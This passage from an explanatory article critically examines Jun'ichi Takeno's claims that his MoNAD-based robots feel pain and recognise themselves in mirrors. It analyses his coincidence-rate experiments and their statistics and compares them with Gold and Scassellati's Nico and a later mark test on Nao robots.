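The conclusion about the homunculus is right, but the argument for it is weak, because a little person in the head would also act on information from below. A better reason is that the module only turns a few labels into other labels, and 72 examples were enough to train it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a theory can include inner agents as long as each is much simpler than the mind it helps to explain, and a network this small easily meets that condition.

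"Control tower" is still a fair description of the association module. According to Komatsu and Takeno, it finally integrates the information from the other modules and sends the selected behaviour back down to them. Takeno could reply that control runs in a loop, since the lower labels shape the output at the top as much as that output shapes them. During the collision, though, the imitation module would make the robot advance or stop, but the association module makes it retreat. The people who wrote the training examples judged that a robot in pain should retreat.

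According to Meiji University, Takeno also says that his program becomes conscious of specific information when a higher-level function receives information about what a lower-level function is doing. This is his way of building Husserl's awareness of being aware into a machine. It brings the regress back in another form, because something higher would have to be aware of the top level.

His answer in the 2008 article is the Triplicity Hypothesis. He suggests that people can feel that they are aware of being aware, but have no bodily feeling of a third level or any beyond it. They handle those levels as symbols, as they do the concept of infinity. If he is right, a model of human consciousness needs only a few levels. But the hypothesis does not explain why receiving information from a lower level should produce awareness. A computer can receive a signal that its printer has jammed and hold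 back the next page, yet few people would call the computer conscious of the jam.

### Does the robot feel pain?

The argument for robot feelings is based on what emotions do. Shoubaky and Sharari list three features: changes in the body or the surroundings trigger emotions, emotions help regulate the body, and they help people reason and make choices. The pain module has a simple version of each. A blocked wheel triggers the module, its label leads the robot to change its movement, and that label affects which behaviour the association module selects.

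A sceptic would say that something could do all this and feel nothing. If qualia are behaviour, as on Inaba and Takeno's account, then acting as if in pain is the same as being in pain. But the sceptic disputes that the two are the same, and the robot's behaviour cannot settle the question.

Beyond bodily pain, Akimoto and Takeno define "pain of the heart" as the unpleasantness and pain that occur when cognition and behaviour become inconsistent. They developed the idea to explain phantom pain, which some people feel in a limb they have lost. They hypothesize that this pain occurs because the brain's picture of the body no longer matches reality. In their colour experiment, the robot's "pain" light came on when the robot needed many passes to identify black.

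The hypothesis fits cases in which patients' phantom pain eased when they saw a reflection of their remaining limb in place of the missing one. However, many people feel a phantom limb that doesn't hurt, even though their brain's picture of the body is wrong in the same way. People can also find a mismatch between expectation and reality funny, as in a joke. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause pain, and it did so in the robot only because the designers had connected the two.

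Functionalist philosophers define mental states by the role they play, so they could accept Takeno's approach and still doubt that this module does enough to count as having pain. A child who touches a hot stove protects the burned hand, avoids the stove afterwards, and may put up with pain for a good reason. The robot did not learn from its collisions, and nothing in the published design would stop it from driving into the same mirror again. A pain state that changed the robot's later behaviour, or that the robot could weigh against a reward, would play a role closer to that of pain in animals.

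The labels on the diagram are not evidence that the robot feels pain either. In 1976 the American computer scientist Drew McDermott warned AI researchers against naming parts of a program after the mental abilities they hoped to produce. Renaming the pain module "wheel error" would not change how the robot moves, so an argument for robot pain has to be based on what the circuit does. The renaming does not prove that the robot feels nothing, because, as Takeno could fairly reply, numbering the cells in a person's brain would not make that person's pain any less real.

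Sharkey's *Could a robot feel pain?* (2024) distinguishes pain from nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, and holds that experiencing pain implies sentience and the capacity to suffer. The pain module does something like nociception, since it detects a collision and its label leads to a withdrawal. *Can a robot pass the mirror test?*, a web article from Conscious Robots, makes a similar distinction. It expresses reluctance to call Takeno's robots self-conscious but grants them "a-consciousness" (access consciousness) of the reflection, meaning that information about it is available to guide reasoning and action. The pain label is available in this sense because the rest of the system uses it, but nothing in the design or the experiments indicates that the robot feels pain.

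### Later systems

Takeno later used MoNADs to model human perception and mental illness. In *Simulation of the Cognitive Process in Looking at Rubin's Vase*, Matsumoto, Xu and Takeno (2017) simulated how people look at a drawing that can appear as either a white vase or two dark faces. In *Professor Jun'ichi Takeno* (2017), an interview published by the Moscow university MEPhI, he describes a MoNAD as an analogue of a single human thought. He says his group used it to explain why people think they see the vase and the faces simultaneously, and how associative memory works, but he calls such explanations a hypothesis.

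Most people see one figure at a time and switch between the two. A MoNAD's label loop could plausibly produce this, because a network that had settled on "vase" would tend to stay there until something shifted it towards "faces".

Other models concern dissociative identity disorder (DID), once called multiple personality disorder. Hoshino and Takeno published a first paper on it in 2016. In *A Consideration of the Pathogenesis of DID from a Robot Science Perspective* (2019), Watanabe, Hoshino and Takeno added new mechanisms to the conscious system to simulate the symptoms of dissociation and the way the disorder develops. They believe such models can give a more objective understanding of the illness. A simulation that reproduces the symptoms shows one way they could arise. To find out whether they arise that way in patients, researchers would need to test the model's predictions clinically.

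## Testing whether the robot tells itself from others

A program decides whether the partner in front of the robot is the robot itself by comparing the coincidence rate with a threshold. This rate is the percentage of steps on which the robot makes the same movement as the partner it is imitating. The LED controller lights the blue lamp on each of these steps. Takeno counts the partner as "self" if the rate is at least 60 per cent. The robot that Staedter described in 2005 also had two red lamps for its own behaviour and two green ones for its partner's.

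The threshold, like the comparison, sits outside the trained modules. The modules were trained to recognise and copy movements, and none of the training examples covered what "self" means. The published accounts also describe no way for the result to feed back into the modules, so the robot goes on treating a partner classified as "self" exactly as it did before. By contrast, a chimpanzee that passes Gallup's test does something new by touching the mark.

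The comparison is easy to rebuild from the codes that Shoubaky and Sharari published. "Both advance", "both stop" and "both retreat" would count as matches, and the other two labels as mismatches.

The rate depends on what the module recognises, which may differ from what the robots do. A mirror image always moves with the robot, so an observer who made no mistakes would record 100 per cent, and any shortfall must come from errors in sensing, recognition or timing. The robot doesn't need to imitate its reflection to match it, since the image would match random movements just as well. Imitation matters when the partner is independent, because a robot can then match its partner by copying it, without being connected to it.

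### The partners and the results

The abstract of the 2005 paper *Experiments and examination of mirror image cognition using a small robot* lists four partners for the self robot:

- its own mirror image
- another robot that intentionally performs imitative behaviour
- a robot that it controls through cables
- a robot that moves at random

The last three are meant to rule out other explanations. A partner that matches the robot might be a reflection, another individual copying it on purpose, or one that happens to make the same movements.

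The 2008 article leaves out the random robot. For the other conditions, Takeno used a mirror that reflected 98 per cent of infrared light, while an ordinary mirror reflects about 85 per cent. The same Khepera II served as both the controlled robot and the other robot. As the controlled robot, it ran a simple program that carried out commands sent through the cables. Takeno then removed the cables and installed the three-module conscious system to make it the other robot, so differences in hardware can't explain the difference in results between these two conditions.

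Komatsu and Takeno repeated the experiments on the e-puck with the six-module system and added a condition in which they delayed the signals to the controlled robot. The approximate coincidence rates were:

| Partner | Khepera II (2008 article) | e-puck (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 70% | 95% |
| Controlled robot | 60% | 76% |
| Controlled robot, delayed signals | Not reported | 36% |
| Other robot | 50% | 49% |

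The three partners common to both experiments ranked in the same order each time, which is the best evidence that the measure reflects a real difference. The gap between the mirror image and the other robot also grew from about 20 percentage points to 46.

Takeno attributes the order to the partner's complexity. A mirror image adds only imperfect reflection and interference with the infrared sensors. A controlled robot adds wheel friction, small differences in its motors and sensors, and its own program. The other robot has a whole conscious system. But the rate fell by 40 points with the 2010 delay, which barely changed the partner's complexity. A better explanation is how closely in time the partner's movements follow the robot's.

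Neither article's text gives the number of runs, their length or how much the rates varied between them. These omissions matter most for the Khepera II, whose rates are only ten points apart. Suppose that the other robot's true rate is 50 per cent and that each step is independent of the last. The other robot would reach the 60 per cent threshold and be misclassified about a quarter of the time in a count of 20 steps, and about 3 per cent of the time in a count of 100. Real steps are not independent, because a robot that is advancing usually keeps advancing for a while, so reliable classification would need longer counts than these.

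### What "100%" means in the title

The "100% Mirror Image Cognition" in the title of the 2008 article refers to how often the robot identified its reflection, although it matched the reflection on only about 70 per cent of steps. Takeno reports that the match rates for the three partners varied during the experiments but never crossed, so the mirror image always ranked above the controlled robot. He adds that this requires all the robots to have the same functional specifications.

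Staedter and Conscious Robots both treat the share of matching steps as the share of correct verdicts. Staedter wrote that the robot understood the image to be itself 70 per cent of the time, and Conscious Robots says the robots passed with 70 per cent accuracy. Staedter also wrote that the blue lamp flashed less often at the mirror than in other experiments, the opposite of what the 2008 article reports. She may have misunderstood what she was told, but the article cites her report without mentioning the conflict.

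The strength of a 100 per cent claim also depends on the number of runs. Even 20 correct verdicts in 20 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

The e-puck did not meet the standard that the rates never cross. For a time, its rate with the controlled robot was higher than its rate with the mirror, where false detections occurred at the start. The controlled robot then drifted out of step, and the e-puck's rate with it dropped. The e-puck therefore averaged a higher rate with the mirror, but a program that ranked the partners too early would have put them in the wrong order.

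### How much agreement would chance produce?

If two robots choose independently between advancing, stopping and retreating, the expected rate of agreement is

*C* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + *p*₃*q*₃

where each *p* is the share of time one robot spends on a behaviour and each *q* is the other robot's share. If both divide their time equally, *C* is one third, or 33 per cent. The mirror rates are far above that, and the other robot's 49 or 50 per cent is moderately above it.

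The equal shares are an assumption, though, and the articles don't report how often the robots performed each behaviour. If both robots hardly ever stopped and split their time evenly between advancing and retreating, chance alone would produce about 50 per cent. The other robot's rate might therefore reflect some successful imitation or none. A rate for the random robot would have helped by showing how often the self robot matches a partner that ignores it.

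Two robots that copy each other may never match. Suppose both update at the same moment, each copying what the other did on the previous step. If one is advancing and the other has stopped, they swap behaviours at every step and never match. If they take turns instead, they match after the first copy and stay matched. A rebuilder should therefore record the timing of both programs, since the other robot's rate could depend on timing as much as on the quality of the imitation.

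### Ways to change the verdict

On the Khepera II, the threshold is 60 per cent, the same as the controlled robot's rate. Takeno chose it because he regards the controlled robot as part of the self robot's body and wanted to judge other partners by that standard. This makes sense as calibration, but if the controlled robot's rate fluctuates evenly around the threshold, the program will classify it as "self" about half the time. It would be better to choose the threshold from one set of runs and test it on another.

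Delay can reverse the robot's judgement of whether its partner is itself or another, even when control of the partner hasn't changed. In a simple model, the robot holds each movement for *L* steps and the partner makes the same movement *d* steps late, with *d* smaller than *L*. Their movements differ for the first *d* steps of each movement, so the coincidence rate is 1 − *d*/*L*. If delay were the only source of error, the e-puck's rates of 76 and 36 per cent would correspond to lags of about a quarter and nearly two thirds of a movement.

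With the delay, a robot under the e-puck's complete control scored lower than an independent one. Komatsu and Takeno say that when the delayed rate fell below the undelayed one, the robot had to stop regarding its partner as part of itself. They draw no firm conclusion and say the question needs more study.

A partner can also score too high. Takeno concedes in the 2008 article that the robot can't tell itself from every other robot. If another robot moves and senses better than the self robot, the program will classify it as part of the self. This weakens the 2005 plan to rule out a partner that copies on purpose, because the plan works only if the partner copies poorly enough.

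From this concession, Takeno predicts that the brain will accept an artificial limb as its own if the limb responds at least as well as a natural one. People make this kind of error in the rubber-hand illusion. They see a fake hand being stroked while feeling the same strokes on their own hidden hand, and the fake hand starts to feel like theirs. The European Commission reports that the Dutch-based researcher Pablo Lanillos and his colleagues produced a similar effect in a robot. But a person under the illusion still knows that the hand is rubber, whereas Takeno's program relies only on the coincidence rate.

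The published experiments also don't include a stationary partner, such as a plain wall. The robot's infrared sensor would detect the wall getting closer whenever the robot advanced and farther away whenever it retreated. A mirror image approaches twice as fast as a wall, so a well-trained network could separate the two by speed. If it didn't, it would register the wall as a partner that copied every advance and retreat, and the program could classify the wall as "self". Someone rebuilding the robot could check this in a few minutes.

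### What does a pass show?

Takeno counts the controlled robot as part of the self robot's body because it moves on commands the self robot sends through cables, as a hand or foot moves on a person's commands. The mirror image matches the self robot more often than this body part does. He concludes that the image is "closer to the self than a part of the self" and that the robot has recognised itself. He also thinks the result supports the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's view that infants form a sense of self through their reflections.

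The argument depends on the assumption that whatever matches a robot more closely belongs more closely to its self. This is Inaba and Takeno's conjecture about divergence again, so the experiment can't independently support it. In the delay condition, the cables were still in place, so by Takeno's first premise the delayed robot was still part of the body, yet it scored below a separate robot. He could reply that people also stop feeling that a hand is theirs when they see it move late. That would be a good reply, but it makes timing the test of what belongs to the body, so the cables would no longer show that the robot is part of it. Lacan's theory is about how infants develop, but the experiments used a robot that the group had already trained.

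Conscious Robots expresses reluctance to call these robots self-conscious, and Pentti Haikonen gave a more general reason for such caution in 2007. He argued that very simple machinery can pass a mirror test, so passing one doesn't demonstrate self-consciousness.

Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, gave a detailed example of how simple the machinery can be. Their robot, Nico, had a camera and one arm. It considered three explanations for each moving object it saw: the object was Nico itself, someone else, or something inanimate that appeared to move because of noise. For the "self" explanation, the program multiplied together the probabilities of what it had observed at each step:

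*L*(self) = *P*(*M*₁ | *Φ*₁) × *P*(*M*₂ | *Φ*₂) × …

*M* records whether the object moved, and *Φ* records whether Nico's motors were running. Nico watched its own arm for four minutes and learned that it saw movement 73 per cent of the time when its motors were running and 11 per cent when they were not.

Suppose an object moves while Nico's motors are still. Under the "self" explanation, the probability of this is 0.11. Under "someone else", it depends on whether the other person's motors are running, which Nico can't observe. If Nico treats both possibilities as equally likely, the probability is the average of 0.73 and 0.11, or 0.42. That single observation favours "someone else" by nearly four to one, and further observations quickly add to the difference.

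Gold and Scassellati ran the whole procedure 20 times and published confidence intervals. In every run, Nico classified its reflection as itself after one complete arm movement. It also correctly classified Gold as someone else while he sat, drank water or juggled. They concluded that the mirror test may have nothing to do with self-awareness, and may only measure how well an organism adapts to a new kind of visual feedback. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*, Scassellati calls the method "this dumb simple algorithm" and says self-awareness implies an ability to reflect on oneself, which Nico lacks.

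Takeno's experiments were harder in one respect, because his robot faced an identical one meant to imitate it, while Gold did not try to move in time with Nico. Nico registered only whether something was moving, so a person who started and stopped with it might well have been classified as "self". But Nico learned its probabilities from its own movements and needed no hand-set threshold, and its published results show how often the method worked.

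Takeno calls his result the world's first successful mirror image cognition, but the magazine says the same of Nico. Takeno dates his success to September 2004, and Gold and Scassellati had a conference paper on robotic self-recognition through motion that year.

Takeno answers Haikonen and Gold with his distinction between engineering and explaining consciousness. This describes his aims fairly, because Gold and Scassellati did not set out to build a conscious machine. But it doesn't make the mirror test evidence of consciousness. In his own robot, the MoNADs recognise and imitate the movements, and then ordinary code counts the matches and applies the threshold. Takeno says that sort of program has no connection with consciousness.

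One could test whether the MoNADs contribute anything more by replacing the imitation module with a fixed table that turns infrared readings and the last motor command into a label and a movement, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. If the coincidence rates stayed about the same, the mirror results would give no reason to prefer a MoNAD to a table. If the table did much worse, that would be evidence that the module's design matters, but Takeno would still need an argument connecting that design with consciousness.

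### Adding the mark

*Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) sets out what a subject must do to pass Gallup's test properly. It must identify the image as its own, notice that the mark is unusual, have a motive to respond, work out where the mark is on its own face, and reach for it. Takeno's experiments deal only with identifying the image, which can be helped by the image moving when the subject moves. His robots had no arm to reach with, and the infrared sensors they used to follow their partners would not have detected a spot of dye.

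Later robots attempted more of the task. Physics Today's *Student developing first self-aware robot* (2012) describes software for Nico, worked on by Yale doctoral student Justin Hart, that recognised the robot's arm by appearance alone. Hart still aimed to pass the classic test, although Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror* reported that Nico had passed. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Lanillos's group had a robot learn in front of a mirror to predict what it would sense when it moved. The robot identified itself by accumulating evidence that its predictions were right. This method resembles Takeno's coincidence rate, except that Lanillos's robot learned what to expect.

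Hoffmann and colleagues added the mark themselves. They trained a neural network to reproduce the face of Nao, a small humanoid robot, so that anything new on the face showed up as a difference between the reproduction and the camera image. The program treated the difference as a target and used a mapping the robot had learned earlier to convert the target's position into joint angles for the arm. The researchers tried the system on two Nao robots with completely different faces.

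Putting a mark on a MoNAD robot would make the test harder, but a pass would still be weaker evidence of self-recognition than it is for a chimpanzee. Nobody taught Gallup's chimpanzees to touch the dye, and critics have objected when researchers used rewards to train monkeys to do so. If a robot's designers built in a response to marks, its pass would be no stronger evidence than that of the trained monkeys.

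A more informative version would not train the robot on the response being tested. An experimenter could teach an e-puck to switch off any lit lamp it saw on another robot, and separately teach it to switch off its own lamps when an internal signal indicated that they were on. The experimenter would then light a lamp on the e-puck that sent no internal signal and was visible to it only in the mirror. If the e-puck switched that lamp off, it would have used the reflection to learn something about itself.
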